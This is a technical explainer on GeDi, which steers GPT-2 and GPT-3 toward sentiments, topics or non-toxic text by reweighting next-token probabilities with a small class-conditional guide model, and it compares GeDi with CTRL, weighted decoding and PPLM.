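# GeDi: steering a large language model with a small class-conditional model

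## What is being controlled, and how it was done before GeDi

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", is a method for controlling one attribute of a large language model's text, such as politeness, sentiment or topic. It acts as the model picks each next word and leaves the model itself unchanged. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues introduced the method in *GeDi*, a 2020 preprint from Salesforce Research. The conference version appeared in November 2021.

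Salesforce's blog post on GeDi gives an example using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the opening "Do I look like I give a", GPT-2 continues with a curse word. With GeDi, it continues with "good impression?" and moves on to advice for people in the public eye.

GeDi uses two models. The base model, here the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, supplies a probability for every word that could come next. The guide, a second model with 345 million parameters, has learned from labelled internet comments to write both toxic and clean text. GeDi uses the guide to estimate, for each possible next word, how likely the text would be to count as clean if that word followed. It then multiplies the base model's probabilities by those estimates, raised to a power that sets how strongly to steer. For example, a curse word can lose most of its probability and fall behind "good",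 which changes how the sentence continues.

Developers now control the tone and behaviour of chat models mostly by training the model itself further, on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, and then directing it with written instructions. Steering at decoding time, as GeDi does, can replace or supplement both methods. In 2020, Salesforce argued for it by pointing out that fine-tuning (further training on new data) was expensive for a large model, could erase knowledge the model already had, and was a poor way to teach a model what not to write. Prompts worked for some attributes, but the results depended on their exact wording. This objection to prompts is now the most outdated of these, since current models follow plain instructions about tone far better than GPT-2 or GPT-3 did.

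### How a language model picks the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones: a tokenizer might split "politeness" into "polite" and "ness". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

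P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

If "thank" has probability 0.02 after some opening, and "you" has probability 0.9 after "thank", then the pair has probability 0.018.

The model produces a probability for each possible next token, and a separate decoding rule chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which suits questions with a single right answer. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses the capital of Australia as an example. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so random sampling will sometimes return a wrong answer.

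In longer passages, greedy decoding tends to get stuck repeating itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that this happens because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2, and under greedy decoding about 74% ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human passages. Drawing at random from the full distribution avoids loops but produces gibberish, because tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one.

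Two common rules cut off that tail before drawing a token. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, so with k = 2 it keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9 it keeps three tokens, because the first two sum to only 0.8. If one token had probability 0.95, top-p would keep only that token, while top-k with k = 2 would also keep an unlikely second token.

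A repetition penalty is another remedy for loops, and it works with greedy decoding. Keskar and colleagues divide the score of every token that has already appeared by a constant θ before softmax, and recommend setting θ to about 1.2. At that value, a score of 6 drops to 5, which cuts the token's probability relative to unused tokens by a factor of about 2.7. In the conference version of *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) ran their sentiment and toxicity tests on GPT-2 both with greedy decoding plus a penalty of 1.2 and with top-p sampling at p = 0.9.

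### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to use a model that writes text as a model that classifies it. For two classes, polite and rude, it reads:

P(polite | text) = P(text | polite) P(polite) / [P(text | polite) P(polite) + P(text | rude) P(rude)]

Suppose the word "please" has probability 0.03 in polite text and 0.01 in rude text. If both kinds of text are equally common, a text with "please" in it is polite with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. If nine texts in ten are rude, that probability falls to 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.009) = 0.25. The results differ because the priors, P(polite) and P(rude), are 0.5 each in the first case and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second.

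A class-conditional language model predicts text given a class label, so it gives P(text | class). Keskar and colleagues used these probabilities to guess which source in the training data a sentence might have come from. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." the most likely source was a legal advice forum on Reddit. They gave every source the same prior because the true proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. The method was sensitive to small changes in the text, and adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the ranking of sources. Any guide model that classifies text using its own word probabilities may have some of the same sensitivity.

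The same rule also describes what a controlled generator should produce:

P(text | polite) ∝ P(text) × P(polite | text)

An ordinary language model gives the first factor on the right, and a classifier gives the second. A designer can therefore train one model to produce the left-hand side directly, or keep the language model unchanged and multiply its probabilities by those of a classifier.

### How researchers measure control

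Judging such a method takes at least two measurements, one of whether the text has the attribute and one of whether it is still good text. Label fidelity measures the first. It is the share of outputs that a separate classifier assigns to the intended class, so if it labels 45 of 50 passages meant to be positive as positive, label fidelity is 90%. This figure needs to be compared with the share for unsteered text. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), a sentiment classifier assigned the target sentiment to 52% of passages from unsteered GPT-2, while human annotators found it in 19%. A classifier with only two labels has to give neutral text one of them, and about half of that text will get the intended label.

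Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable. Predictable text is often fluent, but it can also be repetitive. In an experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while greedy decoding produced repetitive text with a perplexity of 1.50. A steered model whose perplexity rises sharply has probably lost fluency, but a very low perplexity doesn't prove that the text is good.

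Most research on toxicity relies on one set of prompts and one scoring tool. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. A model continues it, and the tool scores the continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic. The innocuous prompts are a more informative test because they don't prompt the model to be abusive.

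Toxicity is usually measured by the most toxic of k samples. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt and reported both the average score of the most toxic one and the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, that share was 48%, which can happen even when only a few percent of continuations are toxic. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 53% in 25 samples and 26% in 10. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only when k is the same, and Krause and colleagues used 10.

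The scoring tool is the Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgements on two samples of 100 texts and found 88% agreement for human writing but 80% for text by GPT-2, so the tool was somewhat weaker on model-generated text, which is what it is used to score here.

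They also read the score as a probability, which is harder to defend. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, note that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text. Even if a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of toxicity on that dataset, by Bayes' rule it means a chance of about 7% where one text in twenty is toxic. The scores can still be used to compare two systems on the same prompts, provided both sets of scores date from the same time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after which new comparisons will be impossible.

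### CTRL: a model that writes in a given class

Keskar and colleagues, also at Salesforce, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text. They began every training sequence with a control code that labeled the source of the text, so the model learned P(text | code) directly. A user supplies a code and an opening, and the model continues the text. With the code Horror, the opening "A knife" leads into a scene with a scream and a spider. With Reviews, it leads to "is a tool and this one does the job well" and a rating of 4.0.

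A code carries over everything its source texts have in common, so a code learned from positive reviews makes the output read like a review as well as making it positive. In an example from Salesforce, a class-conditional model trained on film reviews continues the opening of a novel, in which a woman named Tracy greets two visitors. After a few words the model is writing about a film and its cast. In the preprint, Krause and colleagues add that CTRL is less useful for controlling what a model should not write, because a code selects a body of text to imitate and "anything except insults" is hard to specify that way. The codes are also fixed before training, so adding a new attribute means training a very large model again.

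### Weighted decoding: a classifier scores the candidates

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, left the language model as it was and added classifiers, or discriminators, to the decoding rule. Their aim was better writing in general, so they trained four discriminators: for repetition, for contradiction and redundancy, for relevance to the context, and for word choice. A candidate continuation y of a context x gets the score

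f(x, y) = log P(y | x) + Σₖ λₖ sₖ(x, y)

where sₖ is the score from discriminator k and λₖ is its learned weight. Where the scores are log-probabilities, adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities, as in Bayes' rule.

The system uses a version of beam search that keeps ten partial texts at a time. It extends each one with the language model's ten highest-ranked next words, rescores the resulting 100 candidates, and samples ten to continue. Human judges preferred its stories to the plain language model's by 47% to 32%, so rescoring can improve text.

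The computation needed for rescoring grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because a discriminator has to process each one separately. A hundred candidates per step is manageable, but covering GPT-2's whole vocabulary would take about 50,000 classifier passes for a single token. Restricting the candidates saves computation but limits control, because the discriminators never score the words left out. If only the language model's ten most likely words are rescored and all ten are offensive, the next word will be offensive too.

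### PPLM: gradients adjust the hidden states

The Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, avoids scoring candidates one by one. Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber AI, attach a small attribute model to GPT-2. It can be a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, so a new attribute is cheap to add. As a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) writes, it stores hidden states for the earlier tokens and consults them for each new one. PPLM changes these stored states, H, by an amount ΔH that starts at zero and grows in steps:

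ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log P(attribute | H + ΔH)

The gradient is the direction that makes the attribute more likely, α is the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the step. After 3 to 10 such steps, the model computes new next-token probabilities from the altered states, and the decoder samples a token. The process then repeats for the next token. Given the opening "The potato", the model wrote that the potato "is a pretty bad idea" when steered towards negative sentiment, and described a much-loved recipe for potato chips when steered towards positive sentiment.

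Unconstrained, this procedure soon produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier. To limit this, Dathathri and colleagues add a penalty on the divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions, and sample from a weighted geometric mean of the two, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one.

PPLM's weakness is speed. Each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the large model. Krause and colleagues estimate that ten updates add about twenty times the computation of ordinary generation at the first token, and the factor increases as the text gets longer. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation of at most 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Because PPLM was so slow, they tested it on only 10,000 of their prompts, with 10 continuations per prompt instead of the 25 they used for other methods. Having fewer continuations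 tends to make PPLM look better in a worst-case comparison.

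## How GeDi scores every possible next token

GeDi uses a class-conditional language model as its classifier. Each run of this model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so GeDi can run it once per class and then use Bayes' rule to classify all 50,000 or so possible next tokens. This avoids both PPLM's gradient updates and weighted decoding's scoring of candidates one at a time.

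The guide is a single network that takes one of two codes as input, followed by the text. The control code, c, labels the wanted class, and the anti-control code, c̄, labels the unwanted one. In a guide that steers towards praise, c is "positive" and c̄ is "negative".

### One step of decoding

In what follows, P stands for the base model's probabilities, G for the guide's, and v for a candidate token. Suppose the text so far has t − 1 tokens and GeDi is choosing token number t. Krause and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop:

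1. The base model reads the text so far and produces P(v | text) for every v in the vocabulary.
2. The guide reads the same text twice in parallel, once after each code, and produces G(v | text, c) and G(v | text, c̄) for every v.
3. GeDi multiplies these by two running likelihoods, G(text | c) and G(text | c̄), which record how probable the guide has found the text so far under each code. Every candidate now has a likelihood for the extended text under each class.
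4. Bayes' rule turns each pair of likelihoods into a class probability, G(c | text, v).
5. GeDi raises the class probability to the power ω, the steering weight, and multiplies the result by P(v | text).
6. It divides the products by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
7. A decoding rule, such as greedy decoding or top-p sampling, picks a token from the new distribution.
8. GeDi multiplies each running likelihood by the probability the guide gave the chosen token under that code, and the loop starts again.

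Both running likelihoods start at 1. A filter also removes some candidates before the decoding rule picks one. Apart from an adjustment for length, the calculation comes down to two formulas:

G(c | text, v) = G(text, v | c) / [G(text, v | c) + G(text, v | c̄)]

steered probability of v ∝ P(v | text) × G(c | text, v)^ω

The priors of Bayes' rule drop out because the guide learns from equal numbers of texts in each class, which makes both priors 0.5.

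In practice it is easier to work with logarithms. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small for a standard 32-bit number, while its logarithm is an ordinary −230. Salesforce's *Generative-discriminative language modeling for controllable text generation*, a patent on the method, gives the class probability in this form. Let Δ(v) be the candidate's log-likelihood ratio, log G(v | text, c) − log G(v | text, c̄), and let S be the sum of the same ratios for all the tokens already in the text. Then

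G(c | text, v) = σ(S + Δ(v)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A positive Δ means that the token is more likely in the wanted class. The single number S accounts for the whole history, and GeDi already has it from earlier steps. At each new step, GeDi only has to compute Δ(v) for the candidates, and the guide's two passes provide all of these values at once.

### An example with four words

Krause and colleagues illustrate the method with the opening "The party was" and a guide trained on film reviews. The table below uses their four candidate words with slightly different numbers. "Amazing" is ten times as likely under the positive code as under the negative one, "awful" is a tenth as likely, and "okay" and "cinematic" are each equally likely under both. For simplicity, assume that the base model assigns all its probability to these four words, that the guide assigns the opening the same probability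 under both codes, and that ω = 1.

| Next word | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Class probability | Base model | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.30 | 0.273 | 0.545 |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.380 |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

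For "amazing", the class probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.909, and the product is 0.30 × 0.909 = 0.273. The four products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the last column. "Amazing" and "awful" were equally likely before steering, and now "amazing" is ten times as likely as "awful". The probabilities of the other two words don't change.

The word "cinematic" shows why GeDi uses an anti-control code. The guide was trained on film reviews, so with the positive code alone it gives "cinematic" twice the probability of "amazing", even in text about a party. Text generated directly from the guide would therefore drift towards films. But the guide overestimates "cinematic" just as much under the negative code, so the two errors cancel in Bayes' rule and the word keeps the 2% probability that the base model gave it.

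The same thing happens in longer text. The guide that turned Tracy's meeting with her visitors into a film review can also steer GPT-2 from the same opening. In the sample in Krause and colleagues' blog post, Tracy then opens her laptop, shows the group a route through New York on Google Maps and remarks on how welcoming everyone is. The tone is warm, and the passage never mentions a film.

Only what the two classes share cancels. If one actor's name appeared mostly in positive reviews, the guide would favour that name as if it were praise. Ordinary function words can also differ a little between the classes. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the opening "The painting", after which "good" has a probability of 0.1 in positive text and 0.01 in negative text, while "of" has 0.03 and 0.05. The class probabilities are 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", so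 steering favours "good" by a factor of 2.4, even though "The painting good" is ungrammatical. At ω = 1, the higher probability that the base model gives to grammatical text easily outweighs this factor.

### Why multiplying is correct, and when it stops being exact

A simple way to get text with a given attribute is to let the base model write many complete texts and keep only those that a classifier accepts. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, note that this samples from the correct conditional distribution but can be very inefficient. If one text in a hundred qualifies, each accepted text takes a hundred drafts on average. Ideally, a token-by-token method should produce the same distribution without discarding drafts.

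With an exact class probability and an exponent of 1, multiplication does this. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of token v in a text that belongs to class c is

P(v | text, c) = P(text, v, c) / P(text, c)

The numerator equals P(c | text, v) × P(v | text) × P(text), and the denominator equals P(c | text) × P(text). Cancelling P(text) leaves

P(v | text, c) = P(v | text) × P(c | text, v) / P(c | text)

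The denominator is the same for every candidate, so GeDi doesn't need to compute it separately. Scaling the products so they add up to 1 has the same effect as dividing by it. In the example, the products added up to 0.5, which is the probability that a text beginning "The party was" turns out positive. The sum no longer equals that probability if the class probability is raised to a power other than 1.

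The formula requires P(c | text, v), the probability that the text will belong to the class once the base model has finished it. GeDi instead uses G(c | text, v), an estimate based on the guide's training data. If the guide was trained on labelled film reviews, G estimates the probability that a review with this beginning is positive. The two probabilities can differ a good deal. A film review that starts "I expected to hate it" may well go on to praise the film, but the same words in a novel are little evidence of how the passage will end.

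Assuming equal priors causes a similar error. Suppose only one in ten of the base model's continuations would be positive. The class probability of "amazing" is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.009) = 0.526, and that of "okay" is 0.1. The exact method would therefore favour "amazing" over "okay" by a factor of 5.3, compared with 1.8 in the table. At ω = 1, a guide trained on balanced classes steers too weakly when the wanted attribute is rare in the base model's text, and too strongly when it is common.

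Yang and Klein write that GeDi "relies on several heuristics", and in their own method they keep the exponent at 1 because scaling it would depart from Bayes' rule. The description is fair, but an exponent of 1 gives an exact result only if the class probability is exact. Their classifier is also an approximation, and it scores only the base model's top 200 candidates, so they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee the attribute either. GeDi's class probabilities come from a different kind of text, so there is no particular reason to expect ω = 1 to be its best setting.

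### Dividing by the length of the text

Adding up the evidence from every token causes problems in long texts. Krause and colleagues' blog post uses the example "It was amazing, I loved it!" The guide's average loss, or negative log-probability per token, is 2.4 with the positive code and 2.9 with the negative one, so each token adds 0.5 to S on average. The sentence has eight tokens if punctuation counts, which brings S to 4 and the class probability to σ(4) = 0.98.

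If a text continued at that rate for 99 tokens, S would be 49.5. The word "awful", with a Δ of −2.3, would lower S only to 47.2, and "amazing" would raise it to 51.8. Both values give a class probability of 1 to about twenty decimal places. Multiplying every candidate's probability by 1 changes nothing, so the guide no longer affects what the base model writes.

This would be correct if the guide's near-certain probabilities were accurate, because a text that is sure to count as positive needs no more steering. But Krause and colleagues found that the probabilities were poorly calibrated late in a sequence. Small differences between the codes add up even when they are unrelated to the attribute. An average log-probability difference of 0.05 per token gives a class probability of 0.99995 after 200 tokens. Every candidate's class probability can also fall to almost 0. The ratios between such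 tiny numbers are still usable if the program works in logarithms, but they are lost if the numbers round to zero.

The remedy is to take the t-th root of each likelihood before applying Bayes' rule, which is the same as dividing the log-likelihoods by the number of tokens:

G(c | text, v) = σ((S + Δ(v)) / t)

The guide now classifies by the average evidence per token, which keeps the class probability away from 0 and 1. For the hundredth token in the example, "amazing" gets σ(0.518) = 0.627 and "awful" gets σ(0.472) = 0.616. The two probabilities differ again, but only by a factor of 1.018. At t = 1, with S at zero, they differ by a factor of 10.

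Averaging preserves the guide's signal but weakens it as the text grows, because each new token counts for only 1/t of the total. This helps explain why Krause and colleagues used steering weights of 30 or more, since a factor of 1.018 raised to the power 30 becomes about 1.7. It also means that a fixed weight steers much harder near the beginning of a text than later. The averaged quantity is no longer a true posterior probability, even for the guide's own film reviews, so it is best read as a score between 0 and 1.

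### Training the guide

For the 2021 conference version, Krause and colleagues started from the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it further on labelled text, with the matching code in front of each example, as in CTRL. The training objective is the ordinary one for a language model. For a text of T tokens with class c, the loss is

L_gen = −(1/T) × [log G(x₁ | c) + log G(x₂ | x₁, c) + … + log G(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁, c)]

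averaged over all the training texts. This is the generative loss. Training takes less than a day on a single GPU, and the base model plays no part in it.

The generative loss rewards the guide for predicting each text under its correct code, and never directly for telling the classes apart. Most words in a review are about equally likely whatever the reviewer thought of the film, so a model can reach a fairly low loss while making little use of the code. The October 2020 preprint therefore added a discriminative loss, which trains the guide to classify whole texts:

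L_disc = −log G(c | text), where G(c | text) ∝ e^(b_c) × G(text | c)^(α/T)

L = λ × L_gen + (1 − λ) × L_disc

Here λ sets the balance between the two losses, and λ = 1 gives purely generative training. Training also adjusts a scale α and a bias b_c for each class. Dividing by length makes the class probabilities less extreme, and the scale partly offsets this. For "It was amazing, I loved it!", the average evidence of 0.5 per token gives a class probability of 0.62 when α = 1 and 0.98 when α = 8. The bias acts as a prior. In the preprint, Krause and colleagues also used a bias of 2 to stop texts from ending too early.

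Training can lower the discriminative loss by making a text more probable under its correct code or less probable under the wrong one. Making positive reviews less probable under the negative code helps separate the classes but doesn't improve next-token prediction, so the guide can become a better classifier while becoming a worse language model.

Krause and colleagues compared different values of λ and found that adding the discriminative loss raised classification accuracy and label fidelity but worsened perplexity. One of their tests used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Label fidelity as judged by people was 75.3% with purely generative training and 81.8% at λ = 0.75.

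The blog post presents the mixed loss as a way to make guides steer more effectively. In tests of steering another model, the results supported this for topics but not for sentiment. With a guide for news topics, label fidelity was 61% with the purely generative loss (λ = 1) and 74% with the mixed loss (λ = 0.8). For sentiment, the purely generative guide gave slightly stronger control, although its negative passages read less like text from a book.

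A guide that only scores candidates doesn't need to write well, because the base model provides the fluency. But its probabilities must be reasonable, since an overconfident guide will shift the output too much toward or away from words that are only weakly associated with the class. The Salesforce patent suggests that the generative loss may help by keeping the guide's log-probabilities better calibrated.

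The conference version trains the guide with only the generative loss, without a learned scale or bias. The blog post and the patent still describe the loss that mixes generative and discriminative terms, so a description of GeDi can refer to either training method. Results from the preprint and the conference paper can also come from guides trained differently, even where the decoding method is the same.

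### Covering many topics with two codes

Sentiment and toxicity each have two classes, but a news guide may need to cover world affairs, sport, business and science. One solution, included in Salesforce's patent, is to give each topic its own code and compare the likelihoods the guide computes with each code. This takes one pass per topic.

Krause and colleagues instead turned the choice of topic into a yes-or-no question. The control code is "true" followed by the name of the topic, and the anti-control code is "false" followed by the same name. Their example is a sentence about how *T. rex* grew to its massive size during adolescence. The guide needs only two passes over the sentence, one after "true science" and one after "false science", however many topics there are. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that "science" is the right label.

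Half of the training examples pair a text with "true" and its real topic, and the other half pair a text with "false" and a randomly chosen wrong topic. The guide therefore learns "false science" from reports on sport, business and world affairs. Both codes are followed by news text, so the style of news writing cancels, as "cinematic" did, leaving mostly the difference in subject.

The topic's name is an ordinary word in the guide's input, so a user can enter a word that was never a training label, such as "climate". The guide started as GPT-2 and already represents "climate" as related to words such as "ocean" and "carbon". Krause and colleagues think this is why it can often steer towards topics it wasn't trained on, though less reliably than towards its training topics.

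### Speed and access

For each new token, GeDi needs two passes of the guide, while an ordinary classifier built on the same network would need about 50,000, roughly 25,000 times as many. The guide's output layer is larger because it produces a probability for each token instead of a single number, but this adds relatively little computation, since most of a transformer's computation happens in the earlier layers. A classifier that reads text in both directions, such as BERT, would be even slower. Adding a word changes its internal states for all the earlier words, so it would have to process the whole text again for every candidate.

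Another option is to use a classifier small enough to score the entire vocabulary quickly. Krause and colleagues tried this with an LSTM, an older and simpler kind of network, with 600 hidden units. It ran slightly slower than GeDi, used more memory and gave weaker control. In the sentiment test, its label fidelity was 73%, compared with 96% for GeDi, and its text had a higher perplexity (16.6 compared with 13.5). In the toxicity test, a separate classifier marked 18% of its outputs as toxic, compared with 8% for GeDi at the same perplexity. A large guide therefore seems worth using, provided that it doesn't have to run once per candidate token.

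They also timed the generation of 256-token texts on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017:

| Method | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

GeDi takes 58% longer than plain GPT-2, and PPLM takes about 33 times as long as GeDi. The 58% is roughly what you would expect from the models' sizes, since two passes through the guide's 345 million parameters amount to 690 million, or 46% of the base model's 1.5 billion. The guide's computation doesn't depend on the base model, so the relative overhead shrinks as the base model grows. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the same calculation gives 0.4%.

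GeDi needs the base model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights, hidden states or gradients. The guide and the base model must use the same tokenizer, because GeDi multiplies their probabilities token by token. If the two models split words differently, their lists of probabilities don't match. A user can replace the base model with a larger one without retraining the guide, as long as the vocabulary stays the same.

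GeDi also needs the base model's probabilities for the next token, which a service that returns only finished text does not provide. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned log-probabilities for up to 100 candidates. For each new token, Krause and colleagues sent GPT-3 the text so far in a separate request, reweighted the 100 candidates, and added the chosen token to the text. Every token outside the 100 received a probability of zero, so GeDi could not choose a harmless word that GPT-3 had ranked 101st, however high the guide would have scored it. PPLM could not run on GPT-3 because the interface gave no access to hidden states or gradients.

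## Setting the steering weight: attribute strength against fluency

Two settings control how strongly GeDi steers. The steering weight, ω, is the exponent on the class probability, and the filter, ρ, removes some candidate tokens. Raising either one usually produces more text with the wanted attribute but makes the text somewhat less fluent. There is no formula for the best values, so Krause and colleagues tuned both by trial to balance label fidelity and perplexity.

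### What ω does to a single token

In logarithms, steering adds one term to the base model's score for a candidate token v:

log steered probability = log P(v | text) + ω × log G(c | text, v) + a constant

With the adjustment for length, G(c | text, v) is σ((S + Δ)/t), where Δ is the token's log-likelihood ratio, S is the sum of the ratios for the earlier tokens and t is the token's position. Differentiating the middle term shows how much the score rises per unit of Δ:

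pull = (ω/t) × (1 − G(c | text, v))

In neutral text, the class probability is near 0.5, so the pull is about ω/(2t). It grows in proportion to the weight ω and shrinks as the text gets longer.

Suppose the earlier text is neutral and a word is ten times as likely under the control code as under the anti-control code. The table shows how much ω = 30 raises that word's odds relative to a neutral word. The last column covers a word that is ten times as likely under the anti-control code.

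| Position t | Odds of the wanted word rise by a factor of | Odds of the unwanted word fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 million | 10²² |
| 4 | 1,650 | 19,000 |
| 10 | 26 | 39 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At a fixed weight, the guide nearly determines the first word but barely affects the hundredth. Early on, GeDi also penalises unwanted words more than it rewards wanted ones. A class probability can't exceed 1, twice the neutral value, so a word can gain at most a factor of 2^ω over a neutral one, but there is no such limit on how much it can lose.

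GeDi also steers somewhat harder when the earlier text counts against the wanted class. If the average evidence so far is 0.5 per token in favour of that class, 1 − G is about 0.38. If it is 0.5 per token against, 1 − G is about 0.62, and the pull is 1.6 times as strong.

Late in a text, GeDi approximately multiplies the base model's probability by the guide's likelihood ratio, G(v | text, c) / G(v | text, c̄), raised to the power ω/(2t). DExperts, a related method from 2021, raises a similar ratio to a constant power, so its steering doesn't automatically weaken as the text gets longer. Making ω grow in proportion to t could produce a similar effect in GeDi.

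These figures depend on whether the token count t includes the user's opening. Krause and colleagues start t and both running likelihoods at 1 in their pseudocode, but don't specify whether the opening counts. Their sentiment test used book openings of at least 150 characters, or roughly 35 tokens. If those tokens count, the first generated token has t = 36, and the tenfold-likelier word gains a factor of 2.6. If they don't, t = 1 and the factor is 62 million. Anyone who reimplements GeDi has to settle this before choosing a weight.

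### What the filter does

The filter ranks the candidates by class probability. Starting from the top, it keeps tokens until their steered probabilities add up to at least 1 − ρ, then drops the rest and rescales. Top-p sampling works in much the same way, except that it ranks tokens by their probability. Here is an example with four candidates after "The meal was":

| Next word | Class probability | Steered probability | Running total |
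|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| good | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| served | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| cold | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

With ρ = 0.7, the tokens kept must have a total probability of at least 0.3. "Delicious" alone has less than that, so the filter also keeps "good", which is enough. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.33 for "delicious" and 0.67 for "good". The filter drops "served", the most likely of the four words, even though it isn't negative. With ρ = 0.4, the total must reach 0.6, so the filter keeps "served" too.

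Under this rule, the filter always keeps a token with a steered probability above ρ, because the other tokens can't reach the required total without it. If the base model gives "of" a 95% probability of being the next word, the filter keeps it, which protects grammar. The filter would also keep an insult with a steered probability of 95%.

Second, the filter doesn't weaken as the text gets longer. Dividing by t brings the class probabilities closer together but doesn't change their order, and the filter uses only the order. At the hundredth token it can still remove up to 70% of the probability, even if the class probabilities differ only in the third decimal place, where some of the differences will be noise.

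The two versions of the GeDi paper define ρ in opposite ways. In the 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues use ρ for the minimum share of probability that the filter keeps, and set it to 0.2. In the conference version, the filter keeps at least 1 − ρ, and the toxicity tests use ρ = 0.8. Both settings keep at least 20% of the probability, but using 0.8 in code that follows the preprint would keep at least 80%, which makes the filter much weaker. The preprint also keeps any candidate whose class probability is above a threshold τ, regardless of its rank.

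### Published settings

The table lists weights that researchers have used with GeDi, with ρ as the conference version defines it.

| Experiment | Base model | ω | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues, sentiment | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 30 | 0.7 |
| Krause and colleagues, sentiment ablation | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.7 |
| Krause and colleagues, toxicity | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 30 | 0.8 |
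| Krause and colleagues, toxicity | GPT-3 | 90 | 0.8 |
| Krause and colleagues, topic | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 150 | 0.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues, sentiment | GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 160 | not given |
| Zhong and colleagues, topic | GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 150 | not given |

CounterGeDi, an adaptation of GeDi for writing replies to hate speech, uses a weight of 1. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) uses the lowest published value, 0.3, in one of its tests.

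Xu and colleagues used the value of 0.3 to measure how well the steered model predicted tweets that people had already written, because the usual weight of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities. When GeDi generates text, it can avoid any word with a low class probability. In this test it had to assign a probability to every word in the tweet, including those that steering had almost ruled out. If the first word of a 20-token tweet is a tenth as likely under the control code, setting ω = 30 reduces that word's odds by a factor of 10²² and multiplies the perplexity of the whole tweet by about 13. At ω = 0.3, the perplexity rises by less than 3%. With the filter on, the perplexity would be infinite if the filter removed even one of the tweet's words. For generating text, Xu and colleagues kept the original settings. They also found that raising ω made GPT-2 disproportionately worse at predicting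 African-American English.

The effect of a given weight ω depends on the rest of the implementation. At the fortieth token, ω = 40 with division by length steers about as strongly as ω = 1 without it. The preprint's learned scale, α, multiplies the evidence before Bayes' rule turns it into a probability, so in neutral text doubling α has about the same effect as doubling ω. A guide that gives more extreme probabilities needs a smaller weight, and so does a system that also uses the filter.

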